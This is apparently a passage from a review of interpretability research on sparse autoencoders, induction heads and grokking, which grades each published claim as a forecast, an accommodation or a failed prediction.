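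Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers in several ways, and for each SAE they had a language model describe 100 features. They then marked words in a text and asked the model to use the description to tell which were marked correctly. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but random versions scored lower in the smallest, which agrees with the earlier result. As a control, they replaced each word's input with new random noise every time the word appeared, and scores fell almost to chance.

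Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. Text may already be sparse, since any passage contains only a few of the possible words and topics. If an input x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz with most entries of z equal to zero, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, a sum of equally few directions. Random networks may also make their inputs sparser, as they appeared to do in small experiments with word vectors. They leave open which effect matters more.

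This weakens the inference from SAE scores to superposition. According to the 2022 theory, networks learn to overlap features because this lowers their loss, but a random network has not learned anything. A high score may therefore reflect the input text, so it is poor evidence that training produced the overlaps.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. They had expected SAEs to find simpler features in random networks, so they measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens. In the trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while in random ones they mostly activated on one or a few tokens. The paper first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the newer title makes it clearer that the paper criticizes the scores. Heap and colleagues say they are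 not claiming that SAEs learn nothing more from trained networks.

Some evidence that trained networks differ from random ones does not depend on these scores. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess is a poor guide to language, because useful chess concepts need not be rare in the way that words are. A feature's effect on the model's output is stronger evidence. When Bricken and colleagues held their Arabic feature at a high value, the model wrote Arabic script after a list of numbers. The SAE was not trained on the model's outputs, so it could not have learned this effect from them.

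### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. They also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, whereas Conjecture had used only twice as many features as dimensions. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other modern designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, explained about two-thirds of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones. Conjecture's success in 2022 therefore depended partly on using data whose features were easy to recover.

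For real activations, mainly from Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, they fixed either the encoder's weights or the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, they let the decoder's directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. On a measure of how well descriptions predict a feature's activity, the milder version scored 0.88 and a normal SAE scored 0.90. The milder version also matched normal SAEs at changing one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, while leaving other facts alone.

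Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard scores are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They have a good case, but the mild version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can still point each feature at something quite specific.

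The completely fixed versions are a cleaner test, and they did worse. With one type of SAE, they explained 58 to 60 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 85 per cent for normal training. On fact editing, fixed decoders scored 0.57 to 0.62 and normal SAEs about 0.73. However, when a classifier could use only one feature to recognise a concept such as a text's language or topic, a fixed random decoder matched a trained one in at least one setting, with both scoring 0.70. Among tens of thousands of features, one will often match a concept by chance. The reconstruction and editing results are therefore some evidence that SAEs learn more than random directions would give them, but a feature chosen because it matches a concept is little evidence of this.

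### Grading the claims

The warning that a sparsity penalty would produce compound features is the best example of a prediction here, because researchers published the reasoning before anyone measured absorption. The warning was tentative, though, and the Arabic example shows that they already had a hint of the effect.

| Claim | Grade | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary learning can find a network's features | Forecast, cautiously worded | It finds interpretable directions, but recovery of the true features is confirmed only on artificial data, and often fails there |
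| Removing superposition in training gives networks without polysemantic neurons | Failed forecast, in part | Superposition disappeared, but neurons still responded to unrelated things |
| Real activations show the same signs of a right dictionary size as artificial ones | Failed forecast | The signs were mostly missing, perhaps partly because of too little training |
| SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons | In-paper test | Successful in two studies, with little advantage in the last layer of one model |
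| Features split as the dictionary grows | Unforeseen finding | Solid |
| Splitting reveals an ideal set of true features | Accommodation | Compounds and curves could also produce splitting |
| A sparsity penalty produces compound features | Forecast, tentative | Successful, in toy models and then in language models |
| Nested dictionaries reduce absorption | In-paper test | Successful, with slightly worse reconstruction |
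| Some features are curves or surfaces | Forecast, loosely worded | Successful in a few cases; their share in splitting is unknown |
| SAE features from trained networks are more interpretable than those from random ones | In-paper test in 2023, later a failed forecast in part | Held for small models, but automated scores overlapped in larger ones |
| SAEs find simpler features in random networks | In-paper test | Successful on one rough measure |

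## Induction heads: found in small models, forecast for large ones

Researchers found the best-known circuit in language models without sparse autoencoders, by studying the weights of transformers small enough to analyse almost completely. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues described attention heads that continue repeated sequences, and named them induction heads. If "Dursley" came after "Mrs" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. Three months later, researchers at Anthropic suggested that these heads might account for most of what large language models learn from their context.

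### How two heads complete a pattern

Take the text "red fox blue hen red", with one token per word. A model that has picked up the pattern should predict "fox", because "fox" came after "red" the first time. Two heads in successive layers can do this:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The vector at "fox" now also encodes that "red" came before, and the vector at "hen" encodes that "blue" came before.
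2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query from the final "red". Its keys depend on what the first head wrote, so the query matches the key at "fox".
3. The induction head copies "fox" from that position and raises its probability as the next token.

A head in the first layer cannot do this alone, because each of its keys depends only on the token at that position and on the position itself. If the text were instead "blue fox red hen red", the right answer would be "hen". But "fox" and "hen" are in the same places in both texts, and both texts end in "red", so a first-layer head gives "fox" the same score in both, and "hen" too. It therefore cannot favour "fox" in one text and "hen" in the other.

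One-layer models copy more crudely. In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied earlier tokens to places where those tokens were generally plausible. Where such a head attends is separate from what it copies, so a head that makes "mind" more likely in "keep in mind" and "bay" more likely in "keep at bay" must also wrongly favour "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

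### Discovery by inspection

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads by measuring how strongly the second-layer heads of a two-layer model drew on the first-layer heads. Several second-layer heads relied on the same previous-token head. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, these second-layer heads often attended to earlier copies of the word that came next. Their article credits Olah with the discovery and mentions no earlier theory that predicted them.

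The researchers then derived two tests from their account. If the heads match and copy whatever they find, they should work on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where knowledge of language is no help, and they did. The weights should also make tokens match themselves and raise their own probability, and all the induction heads scored near the maximum on a summary measure of both properties. The researchers had chosen these heads for their strong connection to the previous-token head, but that connection could have been strong without making tokens match themselves.

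They later found a bug in the software they had used to measure the connections. The corrected figures still showed the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens. So the two-head circuit is the simplest version of the mechanism, and real induction heads can be more complicated.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a more exact test on similar two-layer models. His team replaced each head's attention with an idealised rule and measured how much of the performance lost by deleting the head this recovered. Always attending to the previous token recovered 99 per cent for the previous-token head. A simple matching rule recovered about 65 per cent for the induction head, and matching longer sequences raised this to about 75 per cent, leaving about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained.

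### A bump in the loss curve

In the December article, the researchers promised a second paper on larger models. They wrote that large models form many induction heads, and that these seemed to be a main reason why models of every size can learn from their context. According to the same passage, they had already seen similar heads in large models, so the claim was a forecast only for models that nobody had yet examined. These included the Pythia and Llama 2 families, which came out in 2023 and also contain induction heads.

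The second paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), gives the order of events in its statement of contributions, though not the dates. Olah first noticed a bump in the loss curve of a two-layer model, a short stretch where the loss fell unusually fast. He then had the idea of checking which tokens' losses changed most across the bump, and connected the bump to in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The explanation came after the observation, so it is an accommodation.

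Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers throughout training, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats (units of loss based on the natural logarithm). Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to roughly 0.4 nats and stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, compared with less than 1.2 times early in training.

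Induction heads formed in the same window, where the bump also appeared. This happened in every model with more than one layer and in none of the ordinary one-layer models. Changes in the models' predictions of single words also fit the induction-head explanation. Models got better at completing "The Dursleys" when it had appeared earlier in the text. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The explanation is more convincing because it accounts for new mistakes as well as new successes.

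Most of this evidence was still about timing. The researchers had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, compared with 200 of each small one, so changes that appear to coincide in the large models are weaker evidence. They also pointed out that models might be learning at this stage to combine heads across layers in general, and that induction heads might be only one result.

The researchers were puzzled that the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500, about 0.4 nats, was nearly the same in a two-layer model and in the model with 13 billion parameters. Large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens of a text, so a score that compares positions 50 and 500 misses most of it.

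### The smeared-key experiment

If one-layer models lack the jump in in-context learning because they cannot form induction heads, a change that lets them form such heads should produce it. Olsson and colleagues made the change by mixing each head's key at a position with its key at the position before:

k′ⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the ordinary key at position j, and α is a number the head learns in training. The function σ turns α into a share between 0 and 1. If the share is 0.3, the key at "fox" is 30 per cent the key for "fox" and 70 per cent the key for "red". A query from the final "red" can then match the key at "fox" without help from an earlier head.

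The hypothesis implied that one-layer models with smeared keys would go through the sudden change, and that deeper models might go through it sooner. If induction heads were only one of several major causes of in-context learning, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. In the experiment, in-context learning formed in the one-layer models and formed earlier than usual in the two-layer models.

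The smeared-key experiment is the best test in the paper, because the change could easily have had no effect on the one-layer models. The result also counts against the idea that the jump depends on combining heads in general, since a one-layer model with smeared keys still has only one layer of heads. But a key that mixes two neighbouring tokens may be useful for more than induction, and the researchers tried the change only on models with one or two layers. They concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the jump, and that larger models might have others.

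Ablations supported this for small models. In those without MLPs, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of the in-context learning. For those with MLPs, the researchers considered the evidence only suggestive. They ran no ablations on their full-scale models, which would have required far more resources.

### Why the heads appear suddenly

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied how induction heads form in two-layer transformers without MLPs. Each training example showed two handwritten characters with randomly chosen labels, followed by one of the characters again, and the model had to give its label. At first the models guessed between the two labels in the example. Then induction heads formed, and accuracy rose abruptly from 50 per cent to almost 100.

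To find out why, the researchers trained new models in which they fixed parts of the circuit in working order from the start. They identified three parts that a model has to learn:

- copying information from the previous token
- matching the query to the right key
- copying the label to the output

When the researchers fixed two of the parts, the model learned the third fairly smoothly. Learning all three together produced the sudden change. This can happen if the circuit's strength is the product of its three parts, because steady progress on the parts then has little visible effect until late. The strength is 0.1 per cent when each part is at 10 per cent, 12.5 per cent when each is at 50, and 73 per cent when each is at 90.

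Others had already proposed that interacting parts cause sudden drops in loss, but earlier work on induction heads had paid little attention to copying the label. Singh and colleagues found that distinguishing copying from matching helped explain changes in the timing of the drop. More kinds of characters delayed matching, more labels delayed copying, and either delay postponed the sudden drop.

They also found that ablating any single head other than the strongest made almost no difference. The strongest head alone reached 98 per cent accuracy, as did the other heads together. A researcher who ablates one head at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that none of them matters much.

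### Predicting when they will form

In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Tom Lieberum reported that models could easily learn induction on artificial data with contexts of only four tokens. He believed that the shortest workable context depended on how useful induction was for the data, not on the model. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider later found evidence for this view in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025). No induction heads formed on ordinary English text with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. At a fixed context length, text with fewer repeated word pairs produced weaker heads.

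They then generated text in which they could control two quantities. Frequency is how often a token comes up again after an earlier appearance, and reliability is how often the same token follows it the second time. From 60 trained models they estimated the boundary between forming induction heads and not forming them:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

If repeats occur at 1 per cent of positions, the same token must follow about 89 per cent of the time, but 20 per cent is enough if they occur at half of all positions. Reliability matters more than frequency, which makes sense because copying is useful only if the pattern usually holds.

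A second formula gives the number of training updates, U, before the heads appear. B is the number of sequences in each update and C is the number of tokens in each sequence:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, induction heads should appear after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the number of sequences per batch reduces the updates needed by about 23 per cent but increases the text needed by about 55 per cent. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

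Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens. They estimated the formula's constants from observed results, so the correlation measures how well the formula fits existing data more than how well it predicts new results. Both totals also include the number of tokens per update, which varied enormously between runs, and this alone raises the correlation.

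Anthropic's small models from 2022 allow a rough check of the formula. They trained on about a million tokens per update, in sequences of 8,192 tokens. The formula predicts that induction heads start to form at roughly 0.4 billion tokens, but they formed between about one and three billion. These models had longer contexts than the models used to derive the formula, and their learning rate was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, so the formula's constants probably change with the training set-up.

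### The claim about large models

Olsson and colleagues' boldest suggestion was that induction heads might perform "the actual majority of all in-context learning in large transformer models". They called their evidence preliminary and indirect. It rested partly on extrapolation from small models and partly on examples of heads that did more than literal copying. In the model with 13 billion parameters, one induction head helped translate between English, French and German. Another picked out earlier lines that followed the same pattern as the current one, such as a month followed by an animal, and put about 65 per cent of its attention on the right ones. These examples don't establish how much in-context learning depends on such heads.

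The researchers also had to identify the heads differently, because they could not work out the full circuits of models with MLPs. They counted any head that matched and copied on repeated random tokens. Lieberum used the same test to find candidates in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which other organisations had developed. But a head can pass this test without using the two-head circuit from 2021. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different mechanism, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on that copy's position, and the induction head attends to the position after it.

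"In-context learning" has two meanings. Most researchers mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals, and the model has to complete a new one. Olsson and colleagues used a broader meaning, in which a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones. They explained their choice and noted that the broader measure does not isolate particular abilities. A reader who knew only the usual meaning could still easily take their claim to be about few-shot learning.

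### Function-vector heads

Two research groups had found another kind of head that seemed important for few-shot learning. The output of these heads, called a function vector, encodes the task itself, such as naming a country's capital. Adding this vector to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To identify function-vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, inserted the recorded output, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. In seven of the models, the top 2 per cent of heads by this measure included none of the top 2 per cent of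 induction heads. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent.

Heads that scored highly on one property still tended to score fairly highly on the other, which may explain why earlier studies had found that deleting induction heads damaged few-shot learning. When Yin and Steinhardt deleted induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost little more accuracy than with random heads deleted. Deleting function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads did much more damage. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

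The result was reversed on the broader measure, the gap in loss between tokens 50 and 500. In models with more than 345 million parameters, deleting induction heads reduced this gap more than deleting function-vector heads did, although the two effects became closer as models grew. Induction heads therefore matter for the kind of in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues measured, but the comparison does not show that they account for most of it.

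Induction heads may also help to produce function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, and no heads changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that models learn the simpler mechanism first and build on it. They suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop. Olsson and colleagues had allowed for a change later in training when they wrote in 2022 that their case was stronger for the sudden jump than for the end of training.

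### Strengthening the heads

If induction heads were the main cause of few-shot learning, training that strengthens them should improve few-shot learning. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) tested this by mixing short repeated sequences of random tokens into the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Induction heads appeared in earlier layers of the two smaller models, but few-shot results on 14 standard benchmarks hardly changed. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word, the largest model did best when trained only on natural text.

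The snippets replaced some of the natural text in the training data, and models trained on them were worse at predicting natural text, which may have cancelled out a benefit. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that more induction activity means better few-shot learning.

When Sabry and Belz deleted the strongest induction heads from the models trained on natural text, scores on the simpler tasks fell by 15 to 23 per cent. Deleting random heads lowered scores by about 4 per cent in the two larger models but raised them by 17 per cent in the smallest, so the measurements were noisy. These results seem to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's, but Sabry and Belz did not exclude induction heads that also carried function vectors, and losing those may have caused some of the drop.

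### Recall as a test for new architectures

Designers of alternatives to attention have used induction as a diagnostic test. State-space models, for example, carry a fixed-size summary from token to token instead of attending to earlier tokens directly. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues gave such models an "induction head" task, in which a model must recall the token that followed a special marker when the marker returns. Existing state-space models did poorly. The researchers designed a layer, H3, that could do the task. Language models built from it came close to transformers on web text, so the weakness found with the artificial test also mattered for real language.

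Passing such tests turned out to be a less reliable sign. In *Zoology* (2023), Simran Arora, Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues compared attention with gated convolutions, another alternative that can solve simple recall tasks perfectly. Gated convolutions still did worse on real text, and weaker recall of earlier information explained 82 per cent of the gap. An attention model with 70 million parameters recalled such information better than a gated-convolution model with 1.4 billion. The researchers therefore devised a harder test that requires several recalls in one sequence, as real text often does.

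### Grades for the induction-head claims

The evidence from few-shot learning is clearly against the claim about large models, but the claim covers more than few-shot learning, so its grade is mixed.

| Claim | Grade | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Some heads in two-layer models continue repeated sequences | Unforeseen finding | Solid, and other researchers reproduced it |
| These heads also work on random tokens | In-paper test | Successful |
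| A previous-token head and a matching head explain the behaviour | In-paper test | Successful as a minimal account; simple rules leave about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained |
| Language models of all sizes form induction heads | Forecast, but only for models not yet examined | Successful for models with at least two layers, judged by behaviour |
| Induction heads cause the loss bump and the jump in in-context learning | Accommodation | Fits closely, with causal support in small models |
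| Smeared keys give one-layer models the jump | In-paper test | Successful |
| In-context learning scores are nearly equal in small and large models | Unforeseen finding | Holds for the 2022 models, on a measure that ignores the start of a text |
| Induction heads do most in-context learning in large models | Failed forecast, in part | Contradicted for few-shot learning above a billion parameters; unresolved for the broader measure |
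| Three interacting parts make the heads appear suddenly | In-paper test | Successful in small models on an artificial task |
| The context needed for induction depends on the data | Forecast, loosely worded | Supported by experiments on repetition |
| A formula gives the time at which the heads appear | Accommodation | Close fit, but too early for Anthropic's small models |
| Failing a simple recall task reveals a weakness in language modelling | In-paper test | Successful for state-space models |
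| Passing a simple recall task means that an architecture can recall well in real text | Failed forecast | Gated convolutions passed, but recalled poorly in real text |

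## Grokking, a surprise with many explanations

A model usually gets better at new text as it gets better at its training text. In grokking, a network instead learns its training examples early, keeps failing on held-back examples for a long time, and then quite quickly starts getting those right too. Researchers at OpenAI found this by accident, and others have since proposed at least half a dozen explanations.

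### A forgotten experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in tables for operations such as addition modulo 97. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 11 + 2 = 1 modulo 12. The researchers represented each number as an arbitrary symbol that gave no information about its size.

Engineers normally stop training when a network has memorised its examples and is doing badly on others. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), the person training one of these networks went on holiday and forgot to stop it. The team's leader, Alethea Power, told a conference in September 2022 that the team "got lucky" by being "forgetful". MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) similarly reports that Yuri Burda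 and Harri Edwards left experiments running for days instead of hours and were surprised to find that they had worked.

In the paper's main example, division modulo 97, the network was trained on half of the table. It got nearly all of those examples right within 1,000 steps, but took almost a million steps to do as well on the other half, where it improved little before step 100,000. Researchers had already documented double descent, in which the error on new data rises during training and then falls again. Power and colleagues write that practitioners considered double descent unusual, and the delay here was far longer.

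They also reported several facts that any explanation would have to fit. Grokking took much longer with less data. When networks learned to combine rearrangements of five objects after training on 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point of data raised the typical training time by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, removing five points would make training take five to eight times as long. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the network needed less than half as much data as with most other changes to training. When they plotted the output weights, the numbers in modular addition formed a circle, and the rearrangements clustered into sets that mathematicians call cosets.

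### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network adds. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113, and it generalised after about 10,000 passes through its examples. The network treats numbers as rotations. If P is the modulus and k is a whole number, the frequency is w = 2πk/P, and the calculation has four steps:

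1. The embedding turns the input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give a point on a circle, and does the same for b.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two points with the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights score each possible answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), using another identity of the same kind.
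4. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of P, because a whole number of turns leads back to the same point. The network therefore doesn't have to wrap the sum around in a separate step.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With k = 1, each unit is a turn of about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 becomes the point (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 becomes (−0.90, −0.43). The identities combine them into (−0.22, 0.97), which is the point for 2. The possible answers then score as follows:

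| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer leads by 0.38, and with two it leads by 1.60. Modulo 113, a single frequency always gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998, so several frequencies make the right answer much easier to pick out. The network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

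### Which checks could have failed

Nobody had predicted this algorithm. Tom Lieberum found the periodic patterns inside the network, and Nanda then worked out the algorithm from the weights. The team identified the five frequencies by looking at the network, so finding them prominent in its weights does not test the account.

Other checks could more easily have failed. Along each of the ten directions that the output weights use, a single wave in a + b explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variation, although the MLP layer could have mixed the waves in a way unrelated to addition. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

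They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, and the loss rose by only 3 per cent. This is unusually thorough evidence for a circuit, although the five-frequency formula does not explain about 5 per cent of the variation in the outputs. They found broadly similar results with other random starting weights, moduli and depths.

### Looking back over training

Nanda and colleagues then used the circuit to study how the network had learned it. They calculated a restricted loss by keeping only the five key frequencies in the outputs, which measures how well the circuit performs alone. They also calculated an excluded loss by removing those frequencies and testing the network on its training data. This loss rises as the network starts to rely on the circuit instead of memorised answers.

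During its first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised it. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, but performance on held-back sums hardly changed. Between 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised solution and performance on held-back sums jumped. The researchers were surprised that the jump came during this clean-up, after the circuit had formed.

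These progress measures also tested Beren Millidge's rival suggestion, from 2022, that training wanders at random among solutions that fit the examples until it happens on one that generalises. If that were right, there would be no reason to expect steady progress before the jump, but both measures showed it.

However, the measures did not forecast grokking. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism, then apply them to earlier stages of training. Calculating the restricted loss required knowing which frequencies the network would end up using. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not predict when the jump would happen. Nanda told the podcast AXRP that he had tried hard to understand the final network, and that what happened during training "just fell out".

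*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the circuit closer to the start of training. It describes how frequencies compete inside each neuron of a two-layer network. The winner depends on each frequency's initial strength and on how misaligned its phases are, so in principle one could predict the winner before training starts.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that networks without attention contain much of the algorithm before they generalise. The researchers extracted the phases of the waves from networks that had trained on very noisy labels and scored only 0.40 per cent. They then built idealised networks with those phases, which scored 95.8 per cent. The researchers conclude that grokking sharpens an algorithm that was already present. But they supplied the idealised networks' clean wave shapes themselves, so the high score shows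 that the phases were nearly right, not that the original networks were close to solving the task.

### Why more data favours the general solution

Nanda and colleagues explained how their network adds, but not fully why it first memorised and then changed. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a theory to account for this. Training with weight decay minimises

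L = error on the training examples + (α/2) × ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Even when a network gets every example right, it can lower the error by making its outputs larger and so more confident. Larger outputs usually need larger weights, which raise the penalty. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large outputs from small weights.

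"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" argues that grokking happens when a network can use either a memorising circuit or a generalising one, and the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. The network memorises first. Further training can then reduce the total loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one. In a simple simulation with both circuits built in, the delayed improvement disappeared when the researchers made the generalising circuit less efficient or made both circuits equally quick to learn.

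The theory also implies a critical dataset size. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while a generalising circuit already gets new examples right and need not change. To use invented numbers, if memorising adds one unit of penalty per example and the general rule adds 1,000 units regardless of dataset size, the rule has the lower penalty once there are more than 1,000 examples. Because the strength of weight decay multiplies both penalties, changing it should not move the critical size.

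Varma and colleagues tested the efficiency of memorisation and generalisation separately. To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random answers. To isolate generalisation, they used large training sets and checked that more than 95 per cent of the output came from the rotation circuit that Nanda and colleagues had found. As expected, memorising more data required larger weights, but generalising from more data did not.

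### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If a grokked network continues training on fewer examples than the critical number, memorising becomes the more efficient solution again. The theory therefore implies that the network should lose its ability to generalise. Varma and colleagues called this ungrokking and, as far as they knew, nobody had reported it.

They trained networks on all 12,769 sums modulo 113, then trained the same networks on smaller subsets. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the removed sums fell from 100 per cent to nearly zero. This drop, called ungrokking, happened at almost the same subset size regardless of the strength of weight decay. They also saw ungrokking on many of nine other tasks, and there too the subset size usually barely depended on weight decay. Researchers had known for decades that networks can forget old skills when they learn new ones, but here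 the network received no new examples. The result was surprising and specific, and failing to find it would have cast serious doubt on the theory.

Semi-grokking was a weaker test of the theory, which Varma and colleagues say does not strictly imply it. Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of both and reach middling accuracy, or it might end up with only one. The researchers trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 sums each. At least six clearly semi-grokked, and one example reached 83 per cent accuracy. The researchers guessed that many of the six would have generalised fully with more training.

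The experiments also led Varma and colleagues to conclude that the critical size is an oversimplified concept, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns. A network that semi-grokked to about 70 per cent accuracy had trained on roughly 2,000 sums, but ungrokking networks reached the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000.

Nanda had already reasoned in 2022 that memorising gets more complex with more data while generalising does not, so with enough data memorising must become the more complex of the two. Varma and colleagues added a precise notion of efficiency and used it to predict new phenomena. They say that looking at the strength of both circuits during a training run helped them form the theory. Its account of ordinary grokking is therefore an accommodation, and only the new phenomena test it.

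A group at the University of Maryland found another behaviour that fits the theory. According to Quanta Magazine, they trained a network on data that included wrong answers, and it memorised them. After it grokked, it gave the correct answers even where the training data was wrong.

### One curve, many theories

The main weakness of the efficiency theory is that grokking can also happen without weight decay, though usually more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that some other effect of training also favours efficient circuits. Other researchers have proposed different causes for the delayed rise in accuracy.

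| Theory | Proposed cause of the delay | Evidence that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk (2022) | Training wanders until it finds a solution that generalises | Contradicted by steady progress before the jump |
| Representation learning (2022) | The network needs enough data to work out an orderly arrangement of the symbols | Fits a simple addition task, but does not explain semi-grokking |
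| Slingshots (2022) | Sudden spikes in the loss push the network towards a better solution | Grokking also happens without the spikes |
| Weight norm (2022) | The weights start too large and shrink slowly to a size that generalises | Researchers used it to cause and prevent grokking |
| Circuit efficiency (2023) | The general circuit is cheaper but slower to learn | Ungrokking |
| Lazy-to-rich training (2023) | The network first relies on its initial features and learns better ones late | Grokking without weight decay in a small regression network |
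| Numerical stability (2025) | Without regularisation, very large outputs cause rounding errors that stop learning | Preventing the errors allowed grokking without regularisation |

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) proposed the weight-norm theory in *Omnigrok*. They plotted loss against the overall size of the weights and found that training loss was L-shaped, staying low once the weights were large enough, while test loss was U-shaped, so only networks with medium-sized weights generalised. A network that starts with very large weights should therefore memorise quickly and generalise late. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic. This was a good test because grokking had seemed peculiar to small artificial tasks. Varma and colleagues think the result is compatible with their theory, since large starting weights could be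 one reason the general circuit develops slowly.

In 2023, Kumar and colleagues published the lazy-to-rich theory, which concerns how quickly a network changes its features. In lazy training, a network fits its examples while barely changing its initial features, and in rich training it learns new ones. Kumar and colleagues could control the delay by scaling the network's output, and they saw grokking without weight decay.

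In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), Prieto and colleagues studied why grokking so often needs regularisation, such as weight decay. After memorising its examples, a network can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its outputs without changing any answer. Eventually the outputs become so large that the computer rounds the remaining error to zero, and learning stops. If this is right, preventing the rounding problem should allow a network to grok without regularisation, and in their experiments it did. They also found that networks generalised sooner when the scaling was blocked. The explanation passed a new test and also accounted for an earlier failure, since Nanda and colleagues had found that their networks did not grok without regularisation.

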